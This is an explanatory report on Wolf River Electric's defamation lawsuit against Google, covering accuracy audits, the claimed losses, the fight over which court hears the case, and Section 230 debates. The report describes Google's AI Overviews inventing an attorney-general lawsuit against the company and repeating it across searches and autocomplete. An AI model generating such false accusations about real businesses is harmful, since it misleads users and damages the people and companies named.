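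A model can have the information it needs to reject a premise and still go along with it. The comparison with Wolf River is imperfect because a Google user types a few keywords rather than an instruction like the one researchers gave in the drug experiment. The model also had no stored fact about Wolf River to recall, as there was for a well-known drug, so it would have had to notice that the company's name was missing from the pages about the lawsuits.

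The leading query probably cannot explain every false summary. The one that PPC Land found in November 2025 came from a search for "wolf river electric complaint", which does not presuppose a suit by the attorney general, since people have complaints about most contractors. By then, journalists had covered the company's case against Google, so many more web pages had Wolf River's name close to the words "attorney general" and "lawsuit". A language model summarizing an article that reports the claim as false could mistakenly present the claim as true. That may be what happened in November, but PPC Land's account does not establish it.

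### How suggested searches could keep the claim going

Google's suggested searches and the false summaries may have reinforced each other. The loop could start when a few people search for the company's name with "lawsuit", for any reason. Autocomplete would then offer the phrase to others who type the name, and some would select it out of curiosity or concern and read an overview that describes a lawsuit. Some of them would search again for an update, a settlement or a discussion on Reddit, adding to the searches that autocomplete draws on. This would keep the suggestion in place and add longer versions of it underneath.

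Parts of this fit the printouts. The longer suggestions, about updates, Reddit and a settlement, are roughly what one would expect people to search for after reading about a lawsuit. At the bottom of the settlement page, Google listed "wolf river electric lawsuit minnesota settlement payout" as a related search. There was no settlement, but a customer who had read the summary might reasonably have wondered whether they could claim money from one.

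However, these suggestions are imperfect evidence of what people searched for. Google's help page on autocomplete says the feature can predict individual words and phrases from "word patterns found across the web" as well as from real searches. "Lawsuit", "settlement" and "payout" occur together on thousands of pages about other companies, so some of the longer suggestions could have come from the way people write about lawsuits in general, even if hardly anyone had searched for them with Wolf River's name.

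How the loop began is also unproven. People commonly search for a contractor's name with "lawsuit" before signing an expensive contract, and the state's real cases had given solar customers a particular reason to do so. Job applicants were researching the company too. The suggestion may have existed before any false overview, in which case the overviews could have sustained it without causing it. Google could settle much of this by disclosing how many people searched for each phrase, when they began, and how many selected a suggestion. The complaint includes no such figures.

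The false claim could also have spread through web pages. Less than two weeks after the Reddit comment about Wolf River, Google's software could find the comment and quote its false statement in the ordinary results for "wolf river electric lawsuit". If the Reddit user had learned of the supposed lawsuit from an AI Overview, as Wolf River Electric alleges, then a comment repeating Google's own error had become a possible source for later overviews. Wolf River does not allege that any later overview used the comment.

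### How often AI Overviews are wrong

The most direct recent measurement of AI Overviews' accuracy comes from an analysis that The New York Times published in April 2026. Oumi, an AI company, ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI created to test language models. Each question has a single, verifiable answer. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer version of Gemini.

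Oumi also checked whether the linked sources supported the answers. In October, 37% of the correct answers had links that did not fully support them, and by February this had risen to 56%. Readers could not fully confirm those answers by clicking the links. Google objected that the test had serious flaws and did not reflect what people search for.

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy and compared the overview with the snippet when both appeared on the same page. The two were inconsistent in 33% of those cases. A reader could therefore get conflicting medical information from one results page, although the figure does not show which of the two was wrong, and some of the inconsistencies may have come from different emphasis.

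Chatbots have done worse in some audits, though the tests were different. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31%, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. The Gemini assistant did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. It uses the same family of models as AI Overviews but is a separate product with its own instructions and way of searching.

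In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked each to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. Across 1,600 queries, the tools answered incorrectly more than 60% of the time. The study tested whether the tools could trace a passage to its source, a much narrower task than answering a question.

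AI search tools have produced unsupported citations since their early days. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined four tools that predated AI Overviews. The tools' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. These figures are now of historical interest, since the companies have replaced the models and in some cases the products.

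None of these studies measures how often AI Overviews falsely accuse a small business, so the 91% in Oumi's test does not mean that 9% of searches about contractors return a false accusation. The rate is presumably far lower for ordinary searches about a business, such as its address or opening hours. It could be higher than 9% for searches that pair a little-known company's name with "lawsuit", because SimpleQA's questions have documented answers, and often nothing has been written about whether a small company has been in court.

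An overall score can also hide the error that matters most. If each row in the table above counts as one claim, the cited announcement supports 73% of the summary about Wolf River. A summary that got a telephone number wrong and left Wolf River out would do no better on some rows, but it would not have accused the company of anything. Audits that count every error equally are useful for comparing products but a poor guide to the risk of defamation.

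A more relevant test would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose several hundred small companies that no state attorney general had sued, search for each name with "attorney general lawsuit" on different days, and count the false accusations. They could then repeat the searches without the word "lawsuit" to measure how much the leading query contributes. No one seems to have published such an audit of AI Overviews. Researchers can't estimate this error rate from the complaint, because Wolf River chose which summaries to include and did not report how many of its searches returned accurate ones.

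## The lawsuit, the claimed losses and the fight over which court hears it

Wolf River Electric has to show that the AI Overviews about it were false and that Google was at fault, but not how often AI Overviews are wrong in general. To recover its lost sales, it also has to connect those overviews to customers who left. It has fairly good evidence for a few customers in March 2025. Its claims about 2024 and about its overall losses are far larger, and it has made very little evidence public to support them.

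### The five counts

Wolf River Electric's original complaint had five counts, all about the same summaries. The main count, defamation, lists 65 statements as false, though many of them repeat the supposed lawsuit with a different charge. It also claims "special damages", meaning specific financial losses, for sales lost when customers refused to deal with the company.

The defamation per se count covers much of the same text, but because harm would be presumed, the company could recover some damages for lost customers it can't identify, without proving each lost sale. The company also uses this count to call Google an "information content provider", to answer a Section 230 defense in advance.

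Defamation by implication covers text that misleads through what it places side by side or leaves out. The settlement summary, with its consent judgments, is the best example. Most of this count, though, repeats explicit claims from the summaries, and the company doesn't need a theory of implication to sue over those.

The fourth count is under the Minnesota Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which prohibits a business from disparaging another's services with false or misleading statements of fact. The act also covers conduct that confuses people about which businesses are affiliated, and Wolf River argues that Google confused customers about Wolf River's connection to the companies Ellison actually sued. The disparagement argument seems the more natural fit, because rules about confusion usually concern sellers who pass off their products as someone else's. Wolf River wants an injunction (a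 court order to stop) and its attorney's fees under this count.

Finally, the company asks the court to declare that the publications are false, defamatory or unlawful and that Google must remove them. It says search engines and social media companies won't remove such material without a court order. A declaration might be less useful here than against a web page, because Google's software can reword the accusation in the next search.

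The lawsuit seeks more than $50,000 on each of the three defamation counts. Minnesota's court rules require plaintiffs who want more than $50,000 to state only that, so the figure doesn't show how much more is being sought.

In the amended complaint, Wolf River Electric (2025) and its four officers sue together. Some of the overviews about the officers, as the plaintiffs describe them, were worse than those about the company. They included claims that the attorney general had reached settlements with Justin Nielsen, and that Vladimir Marchenko and his companies were banned from operating in Minnesota. Ellison had won such settlements and bans against Avolta and its managers. The amended complaint lists the same lost sales as the original, and none were an officer's personally, so the officers' own claims are mostly about reputation and humiliation.

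### The sales lost in March 2025

The complaint puts a price on the business of four customers, all of whom left within nine days.

| Date | Customer | Reason given, according to Wolf River | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Buyer of a 12.8-kilowatt solar system | Lawsuits that appeared when he "Googled" the company | $39,680 |
| March 4 | Prospective buyer who refused a proposal | Online research showing a suit by the attorney general | $26,400 |
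| March 5 | Buyer of a 44.2-kilowatt system | Text on Google about a suit over savings claims, sales pressure and hidden fees | $150,000 |
| March 11 | Non-profit organization | "Several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office | $147,400 for solar and $26,644.12 for lighting |

These add up to $390,124.12. The New York Times report, as carried by Deccan Herald, puts the terminated contracts in the complaint at $388,000, and PPC Land repeats that figure, but neither explains it. Leaving out the March 4 proposal, which never became a contract, doesn't account for the difference, because the total then falls to $363,724.12. The difference may be an arithmetic mistake, since a $2,000 error, such as reading $26,400 as $24,400, would give $388,124.

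The $150,000 cancellation is the strongest of the four. The customer's concerns, as Wolf River reports them, match the first summary almost word for word, and the company appears to have printed that summary on the same day. Marchenko, the chief executive, told the customer that the claim was false, but the customer canceled anyway. This isn't very surprising, because a company facing a fraud suit has a reason to deny it, and a homeowner has no quick way to confirm that a lawsuit doesn't exist.

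Also on March 5, a customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of the false claim. This is the complaint's clearest evidence that a customer saw an AI Overview, but Wolf River does not allege that this person canceled or attribute a specific dollar loss to the incident. Its statement that there is "no doubt" that "all of these customers" left because of Google therefore claims more than its own account supports.

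The non-profit's projects make up nearly 45% of the total, and the evidence about them is weaker. The words Wolf River quotes mention the attorney general and several lawsuits, but not Google. Most of the overviews in the complaint describe only one lawsuit. Someone at the non-profit could have run a few searches, seen overviews with different dates, and concluded that there were several cases. They could also have heard the claim from another person.

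PPC Land reports that Wolf River provided customers' names and correspondence "showing direct causation". The complaint names no customers, though it gives contract or record numbers for three. Its exhibits are search pages, help pages and a Reddit discussion, with no messages from customers. The company may well have those messages, but a court would need to see them or hear from the customers.

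Google has not accepted any of these losses. In its answer of April 22, 2025, it said it lacked the information to admit or deny the cancellations and denied them on that basis. It denied outright that it had directly caused the company to lose revenue. Besides its defenses under the First Amendment and Section 230, it pleaded that Wolf River had failed to mitigate, meaning that the company did not take reasonable steps that could have limited its losses. Google did not identify any such steps in its answer. Marchenko's attempt to reassure the $150,000 customer is some evidence against the mitigation defense.

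### Reddit and the competitors

Wolf River alleges that the false claim also reached people who had not seen it on Google. Its main example is the Reddit comment of February 27, 2025, about a suit over hidden fees. Another user worried that same day about having shared personal information with the company. On March 5 a third user, who had just interviewed there, replied that there were "major red flags".

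Marchenko told The New York Times that he had found Reddit posts citing the false Google results, including one that called Wolf River a "possible devil corp". That phrase is the title of the whole discussion, which someone started after being hired, finishing the training and getting "a bad feeling about it". In March 2025, Google's listing dated the discussion to about six months earlier. The title therefore seems to come from an employee's doubts about the job, and the comment about the attorney general came months later.

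The people in this discussion were mostly considering work at Wolf River, so any harm from the comment would probably affect hiring first. The company gives no dollar figure for that harm. Courts can sometimes hold the original publisher of a false statement responsible when others repeat it, if the publisher should have expected them to, but Wolf River would first have to show that the Reddit user got the claim from Google. It could ask a court to order Reddit to identify the user, and then question that person.

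The allegation about competitors could involve much more money. Wolf River Electric says rival companies have used Google's statements to tell people that it engages in deceptive trade practices. In the New York Times report, Marchenko said some competitors raise the false claim in consultations with potential clients "to convince them not to use us".

This is plausible, since people often get several bids before buying solar panels, and a salesperson could show a customer the overview on a phone. Wolf River might never learn why that customer chose someone else. But neither the complaint nor the interview identifies a competitor, a date or a lost sale. If a rival knew the claim was false and used it anyway, Google could also reasonably argue that the rival should bear at least part of the blame.

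### From four customers to $210 million

In a letter sent to Google with the complaint, Wolf River blamed the false summaries for $24.7 million in losses in 2024. It raised its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million in its initial disclosures of June 3, 2025, the information each side gives the other early in a lawsuit. Both figures appear in the federal court's order, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes at length.

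The losses given a dollar amount in the complaint are all from 2025, so none of them is part of the $24.7 million. For 2024, the public evidence is the company's account of cancellations late that year, and the company has not published how many there were.

The $24.7 million claimed for 2024 is about 63 times the total for the four customers, or roughly 620 lost systems at the price of the March 3 contract. If Wolf River had lost business at its March 2025 rate every day from September 2, when it says it discovered the false statement, until the end of 2024, the total would be about $5.2 million. That estimate could be far too low, because many people who read about a fraud suit never call the company. It could also be too high, because the nine days in March came just before the lawsuit and may have been unusually bad.

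The larger figure may also be the wrong measure of damages, because the New York Times report describes it as nearly $25 million in lost sales, and courts generally compensate a business for lost profit. When the March 5 customer canceled, Wolf River lost a $150,000 contract, but it also no longer had to supply 104 solar panels and pay a crew to install them. If it would have kept 20% of the price after such costs, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 2024 claim would be worth about $4.9 million, and the claim for the four customers in the complaint about $78,000.

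Other factors may also have reduced the company's sales. High interest rates had made solar loans more expensive, and 2024 was a poor year for home solar across the country. In Minnesota, Ellison's real lawsuits gave homeowners a good reason to be wary of solar companies and their financing. The November 2024 newspaper article was also unflattering to Wolf River itself.

Customers who searched for the company could also find bad reviews on the same page as the overview. The Yelp extracts that Google displayed included complaints about repeated sales calls and an invoice for over $6,000 that a customer refused to pay. Another possible cause appears in Wolf River's press release of February 2025, in which the company opposed two bills in the Minnesota legislature that it believed would discourage people from going solar. Those bills can't explain much about 2024, but they could matter to any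 estimate of later losses.

The overviews may still have done a lot of damage. Wolf River doesn't have to prove that they were the only reason a customer left, since Minnesota courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. But to recover the $24.7 million, it would need a credible estimate of what it would have sold in 2024 without the overviews.

The most convincing evidence would probably be a comparison with other Minnesota installers that had no false overviews. If Wolf River's sales fell by 40% while similar companies' sales fell by 30%, the overviews could plausibly account for some of the difference, but not the whole decline. The company's monthly records would show whether cancellations rose and new inquiries fell when the overviews appeared. It would also help to separate customers who canceled a signed contract from people who never signed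 one, because some cancellations are normal in any year.

Google's records may show how many people in Minnesota saw an overview with the false claim, and when. If 620 households walked away because of it, at least that many must have seen it or heard about it. The $24.7 million would be very hard to defend if the records showed only a few hundred views in 2024, and much more believable if they showed tens of thousands.

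The range in the disclosures is $85 million to $185 million above the 2024 figure, and Wolf River has not published a breakdown. The difference could include sales lost in 2025 and later, a fall in the value of the business, harm to the four officers, and presumed or punitive damages, which depend partly on how much fault the plaintiffs can prove. Some of these overlap. A company loses value mainly because buyers expect lower profits from it, so awarding both the lost future profits and the full fall in value would count much of the same loss twice.

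### Why the case went back to state court

A Minnesota lawsuit can begin when the plaintiff delivers the papers to the defendant, before anyone files them with a court, which probably explains some of the confusion over dates. Wolf River's lawyer dated the summons March 11, 2025, and the complaint March 12, and the company served both on Google on March 14. Google's answer in April still had blanks for the court file number and the judge's name.

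On June 9, Google moved the case from state to federal court, a step called removal. Federal courts can hear a dispute under state law if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Congress allowed this partly to protect outsiders from state courts that might favor their own citizens. The Volokh Conspiracy adds that many large corporations are thought to prefer federal court for that reason, and because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily, particularly on procedural grounds.

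A defendant has 30 days to remove a case after it receives a document showing that the case qualifies. Google filed its notice 87 days after it received the complaint but only six days after the disclosures with the $110 million to $210 million estimate. The parties therefore disputed whether the March letter had already started the 30-day period.

Google relied on *Gibson v. Clean Harbors Environmental Services* (2016), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. The plaintiffs in *Gibson* had sent a letter recommending a $6.5 million payment to resolve their case, which was above the $5 million threshold for federal courts to hear that type of case. The appeals court found that the letter did not start the time limit for moving the case to federal court, because it did not clearly state that the plaintiffs were seeking that amount in damages.

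Judge Jeffrey Bryan found Wolf River's letter much clearer because it named a sum, called it a "quantifiable financial loss" and attributed it directly to Google. Google also argued that the complaint had not stated Wolf River's citizenship, which for a limited liability company depends on its owners. Bryan replied that nobody disputed that the parties were citizens of different states, and that Google had not explained how the omission affected its timing. On January 9, 2026, he sent the case back to Minnesota state court. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) gives the same reason for the decision.

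The $24.7 million figure has already affected which court hears the case, although no court has decided whether Wolf River really lost that much. Bryan needed to know only what the company had claimed and when Google had read the claim.

PPC Land gives different dates, March 12 for service and June 12 for removal. A copy of the original complaint entered the federal file on June 12, three days after the removal. PPC Land also names the judge as John M. Braun, perhaps from a misreading of Bryan's initials, "JMB", in the federal case number.

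### Where the case stands

The case now belongs in Ramsey County District Court, the state trial court in St. Paul. Google can still raise Section 230 and the First Amendment there, because state courts must apply federal law. Google probably can't appeal the remand, since federal law generally bars appeals from remand orders based on a late removal.

The remand is the latest ruling the press has covered. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report of a decision on the merits, a trial date or a settlement. State trial courts get less attention than federal ones, so the parties may have filed motions or exchanged evidence since January without anyone reporting it.

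## The view that Google wrote the statements and must answer for them

A Minnesota court will probably have to decide who wrote the false summaries before it can weigh Wolf River Electric's losses. Wolf River says Google did, because Google built and runs the software that generated them. On this view, Google is in the same position as a newspaper that prints a false article, and Section 230 does not protect it. Several legal scholars agree, though most were writing about AI products in general.

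Eugene Volokh has worked out the argument in the most detail. He founded The Volokh Conspiracy, taught law at UCLA for more than 30 years, and once worked as a computer programmer, according to First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*. His article *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023) came out about a year before Wolf River says it found the false claim. He has since applied the argument to Google's AI answers, and in a 2026 Reason post, *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he wrote that he thinks the article's analysis "remains sound".

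### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the fact that Google's summaries said the attorney general had sued Wolf River, but no page Google is known to have cited says so. Wolf River Electric makes a broader claim in its complaint: "The defamatory statements only appear on Google's platform." The Reddit comment in its own exhibits contradicts this by making the same claim about the attorney general. But the argument only requires that Google didn't get the claim from an outside page, and Wolf River says it saw the claim on Google first.

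Google's system must have composed the sentence if no outside author supplied it. According to the complaint, Google "did not simply archive, cache, or provide access to content" from a third party. Volokh makes a similar distinction in a Reason post about a Utah man who says an AI Overview falsely accused him of sex crimes. An overview that repeats a lie from a web page would be "Garbage In, Garbage Out", but the man alleges that the accusations appeared only in the overview. Wolf River makes the same allegation about the lawsuit claim.

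On this view, Section 230 does not cover that sentence, because the law's protection extends only to "information provided by another information content provider", not information the company provides itself. A provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a company can be the provider of a statement even if other people contributed to it. Wolf River alleges that Google "acted as an information content provider by publishing false statements it created".

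Volokh also argues from the law's purpose in Reason's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He cites the leading early case, *Zeran v. AOL* (1997). Someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran sued AOL for being slow to remove them and lost. The court reasoned that Congress had chosen not to hold intermediaries liable for other people's messages, partly because a service facing that risk would delete anything that drew a complaint. Volokh replies that Congress made no such choice for companies that create messages no third party had expressed.

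He adds that Zeran could at least in theory have sued the person who posted the advertisements, whereas the victim would have nobody to sue if Section 230 protected AI output. This fits Wolf River's situation well, because the attorney general's office and KROC had published accurate accounts of lawsuits against other companies. But this is a policy argument, and a judge could answer that Congress should close any gap in the law.

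The last step in the argument compares Google with a newspaper. If a reporter read the attorney general's press releases and then wrote that he had sued Wolf River, the newspaper could not defend itself by saying the releases were accurate. It would still have First Amendment defenses, and so would Google. Volokh argues in Reason's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the output of The New York Times. But he notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that defamation law limits that protection for both.

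Comparing Google to a newspaper could also hurt Wolf River's case, because it helps Google claim that it is a media defendant and that Wolf River must therefore prove actual malice under Minnesota's *Jadwin* decision. Wolf River could reply that the rule protects journalism and that no one at Google was doing journalism.

### The material contribution test

Most web pages have more than one contributor, so courts must decide how much a service can do to other people's content before it shares responsibility for it. *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (Techdirt, 2023), by the internet law scholar Jess Miers, sets out a widely used test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*. Section 230 protects a defendant if it is an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the claim derives from content it did not create. Google should easily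 meet the first two conditions, so the dispute is about who created the content.

The leading case on that question is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who needed them. It required users to disclose characteristics such as their sex and sexual orientation by choosing from menus. Fair-housing groups said this broke laws against discrimination. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the site had helped develop the discriminatory content because it wrote the options and made people choose among them, as Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* explains. But the site kept its protection for whatever users chose to write in a blank box. The court said a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what is allegedly unlawful about the content.

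Contributing to the page in some other way is not enough. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the operator of a gossip site had chosen which user submissions about a cheerleader to publish and had added his own remarks. A jury found against him, but the appeals court reversed the verdict because users had written the defamatory accusations.

One way to apply the test is to remove what the service added and see whether the accusation remains. The accusations against the cheerleader remain without the operator's remarks, but the accusation against Wolf River depends on a connection that Google's software made. The Wolf River pages themselves contain accurate reports of lawsuits against other companies, one homeowner's account of a sales pitch, and some bad reviews. Volokh says a company whose program makes accusations "out of text that entirely lacks such accusations" is "surely" contributing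 materially to them.

Courts have begun to apply this test to generative AI. In two cases about Meta's advertising tools, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal court in California distinguished between publishing material and contributing to it enough to lose protection, but set no fixed rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same court found that a website could keep its protection while using generative AI to moderate content.

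The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses a ruling on advertisements that Meta's AI tool had generated. The court found it enough that the plaintiffs had plausibly accused Meta of contributing materially to the ads, and did not treat the ads as Meta's own creation. Wolf River's position is stronger on this point because an advertiser gives Meta an ad to work on, while no outsider appears to have given Google an accusation against Wolf River.

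These rulings are early. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks dismissal at the outset. A plaintiff who gets past that stage may still lose later. None of these decisions binds a Minnesota state court, although its judge would probably take them seriously.

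### A link, a snippet and a new sentence

Google can show a reader the same false claim in several ways, and on this view its responsibility depends on where the claim came from.

| What Google displays | Who made the false claim | Likely result under this view |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a false page | The page's author | Section 230 protects Google |
| A snippet copied from a false page | The page's author | Section 230 protects Google |
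| An AI summary that accurately restates a false page | The page's author, though Google's software chose the words | Uncertain, but Google may be protected |
| A new false sentence based on accurate pages | Google | Google is not protected |

The search page that Wolf River printed on March 12, 2025, included the false claim about the attorney general in the AI Overview and, further down, a Reddit comment quoted by Google that made much the same claim. If Wolf River is right, it can sue over the overview but not over the Reddit extract, even though either one would have left a customer with the same false belief. It would then matter which of them a customer had read before canceling.

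Snippets can be more harmful than the table suggests. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for himself on Google and found his name just after the words "indecency with a child". He had nothing to do with such a case, but a legal publication had listed his lawsuit directly after one, and Google's extract joined the end of that entry to the start of his. The appeals court still ruled for Google, which had only provided access to the text and reproduced it.

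O'Kroley's case may be the most useful precedent for Google on authorship. Nobody had accused O'Kroley of indecency, just as nobody is known to have said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River before Google did. In both cases, software combined material about different parties. But Google had copied the words in O'Kroley's snippet from the publication, and a reader could see from the broken text that something was missing. For the overview, Google's software wrote a complete, grammatical sentence with Wolf River as the defendant.

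This view is harder to apply when an AI program faithfully summarizes a false page. In a footnote to his post for Reason, Volokh accepts that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates or summarizes existing material, even in different words. He takes this from the law professor Derek Bambauer, who distinguishes repackaged content from "new semantic content", meaning a claim the original did not make.

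Suppose, for example, that the customer who wrote the Angie's List review had invented the story about the damaged roof. An overview that said "one reviewer says installers damaged his roof" would accurately report what he wrote, and Section 230 would probably protect Google even though its software had chosen the words. If the overview said that Wolf River "damages customers' roofs", it would be presenting one person's allegation as a fact about many customers.

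One of the real summaries falls in between. It said "some homeowners" described Wolf River's sales tactics as "predatory", but the newspaper had quoted one man. A court might think that "some" made little difference, since the article already contained the accusation (and "predatory" may be an opinion anyway). So Section 230 could protect Google for some of the complaint's 65 statements but not others. Wolf River's case is strongest on the false claim that the attorney general sued it, and weakest where the summaries stayed close to what customers had said.

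### Why Volokh thinks this plaintiff is stronger

Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that Wolf River's case is "considerably stronger" than some earlier lawsuits over AI output because the company does not appear to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of tangible economic losses.

Some of the other plaintiffs are much better known. Bensinger reports that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not trust the answer and quickly found it was false, which was one reason the court dismissed the case. A Delaware judge has allowed conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit over answers from Google's former chatbot Bard to proceed, according to Claims Journal (2026). James Keene, whose story became an Apple TV series, is suing over AI Overviews that allegedly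 called him a murderer. He must prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

If Wolf River is a private figure and *Jadwin* does not apply, it would have to prove only negligence. Volokh argues that a private plaintiff could recover proven damages from an AI company for negligent design, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care in building its system. Wolf River would not need to show that anyone at Google knew about the false sentence. Volokh acknowledges a drawback of negligent design claims in *Large Libel Models?*: judges and juries without technical training might have to decide which designs are feasible. He also argues that warnings about a specific false claim could establish actual malice.

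The lost contracts also matter because a plaintiff that relies on negligence may have to show actual harm. A customer giving up a $150,000 contract after reading about a lawsuit on Google is very concrete evidence of that harm. But Volokh's assessment is based on Wolf River's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on whether the company is a private figure. His assessment does not depend on the far larger estimate of $24.7 million for 2024.

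### Can a company say something that no one there wrote?

Nobody at Google is known to have written or read the sentence about Wolf River before customers saw it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) caution in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* that words such as "lie" and "hallucinate" do not mean that an AI system acts consciously or with purpose. Calling the sentence Google's statement may seem odd if the software intended nothing and no employee knew about it.

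The statute does not require intention, though. Its test is who was responsible for creating or developing the information, and a company can be responsible for what its machinery produces. Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, compared OpenAI to Frankenstein, who could hardly create a murderous monster and then deny any part in the murders. The musician Ashley MacIsaac makes a similar argument in his Canadian lawsuit, quoted by Search Engine Journal. He argues that Google would be liable if a human spokesperson had made the false accusations on its behalf, and that it should not have "lesser liability" just because it used software that it "created and controls".

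AI companies may also want to claim free speech rights over their products. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) describes engineers' choices about training data and safety limits as "expressive speech decisions". That may be right, but a company that seeks First Amendment protection on this basis will find it harder to argue that its product's output is nobody's speech.

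Alternatively, the AI system itself could be the "other" information content provider. Reason raised this question about Google's Gemini, because Google trains it and sets limits on it but can't predict every response. But the statute's definition covers any "person or entity", and software is not obviously either. Software also has no money and can't be sued, so treating it as the author would leave Wolf River with no defendant, the outcome Volokh thinks the law should avoid.

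The absence of a human author is a better argument about fault. People at Google have few chances to know about any particular sentence that a system generates automatically, which makes actual malice hard to prove. This is one reason it matters so much to Wolf River that a court accept negligence as the standard.

Google could also argue that each overview is a private answer to one user, and that different users get different wording. Volokh responds in Reason's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that defamation law has always covered one-to-one writing such as personal letters. This seems clearly right, since Wolf River could have sued a rival for mailing the same accusation to the customer with the $150,000 contract.

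### Is rewording always creation?

Language models learn from other people's writing, and AI Overviews also draw on particular web pages. Miers argues in Techdirt that Section 230 protects services that use algorithms to curate and augment third-party content. *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) gives this some support. A locksmith argued that Yelp had created the star rating on his page, but the court ruled that an average of users' scores was still information from users. Yelp had put other people's opinions into a new form, as an overview does.

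Volokh concedes that AI output derives in part from other people's words, but says the same is true of everyone's writing. In his example, a blogger who reposts someone else's defamatory text is immune, but not one who assembles a new accusation by taking each word from a different web page. Daily Journal similarly says that the argument that chatbots merely "remix" existing information should fail if a plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed in any form before the chatbot published it.

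The Yelp comparison also fails on the facts. Five one-star reviews average to one star, as anyone can check, but no accurate summary of the attorney general's press releases would include a lawsuit against Wolf River.

Miers has a stronger point about overly broad rules. According to Hiroki's report on a panel discussion, Miers warned that denying Section 230 protection to every AI system could affect how websites rank, sort and edit other people's content, as they have done for years. This is a good reason not to withdraw protection whenever AI is involved. But the argument for Wolf River doesn't need such a broad rule. Google could keep its protection when it uses AI to rank pages, choose extracts and write accurate summaries, and still answer for accusations that its software added.

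Some of this narrower position has wide support. Matt Perault reached a similar conclusion in "Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT", an article that Reason's *Journal of Free Speech Law* introduces. The lawyer Graham Ryan predicts that courts will deny protection when generative AI contributes materially to content, according to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026). John Goldberg, a Harvard expert on tort law, reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. He found it mostly persuasive and agreed that AI companies are much more vulnerable than "traditional internet platforms such as Google", according to the review as Volokh quotes it in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. Google is now both an AI company and a traditional platform, and Volokh writes in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany,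 Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) that it could be liable in the United States for its AI's output even though it would not be for Google Search.

### What the argument means for autocomplete

The argument is weaker for the searches that Google suggested, which Wolf River also complains about. Volokh contrasts AI output with "some forms of autocomplete" that essentially quote what users have typed. If many people had searched for "wolf river electric lawsuit", Google's suggestion would repeat their words, much as a snippet repeats a web page.

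Google's help page complicates this a little, because it says autocomplete can also use word patterns from across the web. If the software put together a longer suggestion about a "settlement" that nobody had searched for, Google would look more like its creator. Autocomplete also somewhat resembles Roommates.com's menus, since it offers people a list of options. But Roommates.com required users to choose one, while anyone using Google can ignore the suggestions and keep typing.

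Even if Google created a suggestion, a search phrase is not a false statement of fact, so Wolf River probably couldn't recover anything for it. In the Munich case, according to UTS (2026), autocomplete similarly suggested adding "scam" to the publishers' names, and the resulting overview falsely linked them to scams. The court issued an injunction against the false claims in the overviews.

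## The view that the summaries are a fallible search tool, and how courts have answered it

The opposing view is that an AI Overview is a search feature that helps people find what is on the web and will sometimes get it wrong. Google has defended its AI answers in roughly these terms in Germany, Delaware and Illinois, where it has mostly lost so far, but it has argued very little about them in Minnesota. But only the German court has decided who is responsible for a false overview, and Google said it would appeal that ruling.

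### What Google has argued about Wolf River

In its answer to Wolf River's complaint, Google listed the First Amendment and Section 230 among its defenses. Defendants usually name each defense briefly in an answer and argue it later, and Google does not appear to have argued these two yet. It has not explained publicly how Section 230 would cover a sentence that none of the cited pages contains.

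Since then, as far as the public record shows, Google has mainly fought over which court should hear the case. That dispute, which The Volokh Conspiracy covered, had nothing to do with who was responsible for the summaries. Google's public comment about mistakes in new technology, which PPC Land reported, isn't a legal defense, because a company can be liable for a careless mistake.

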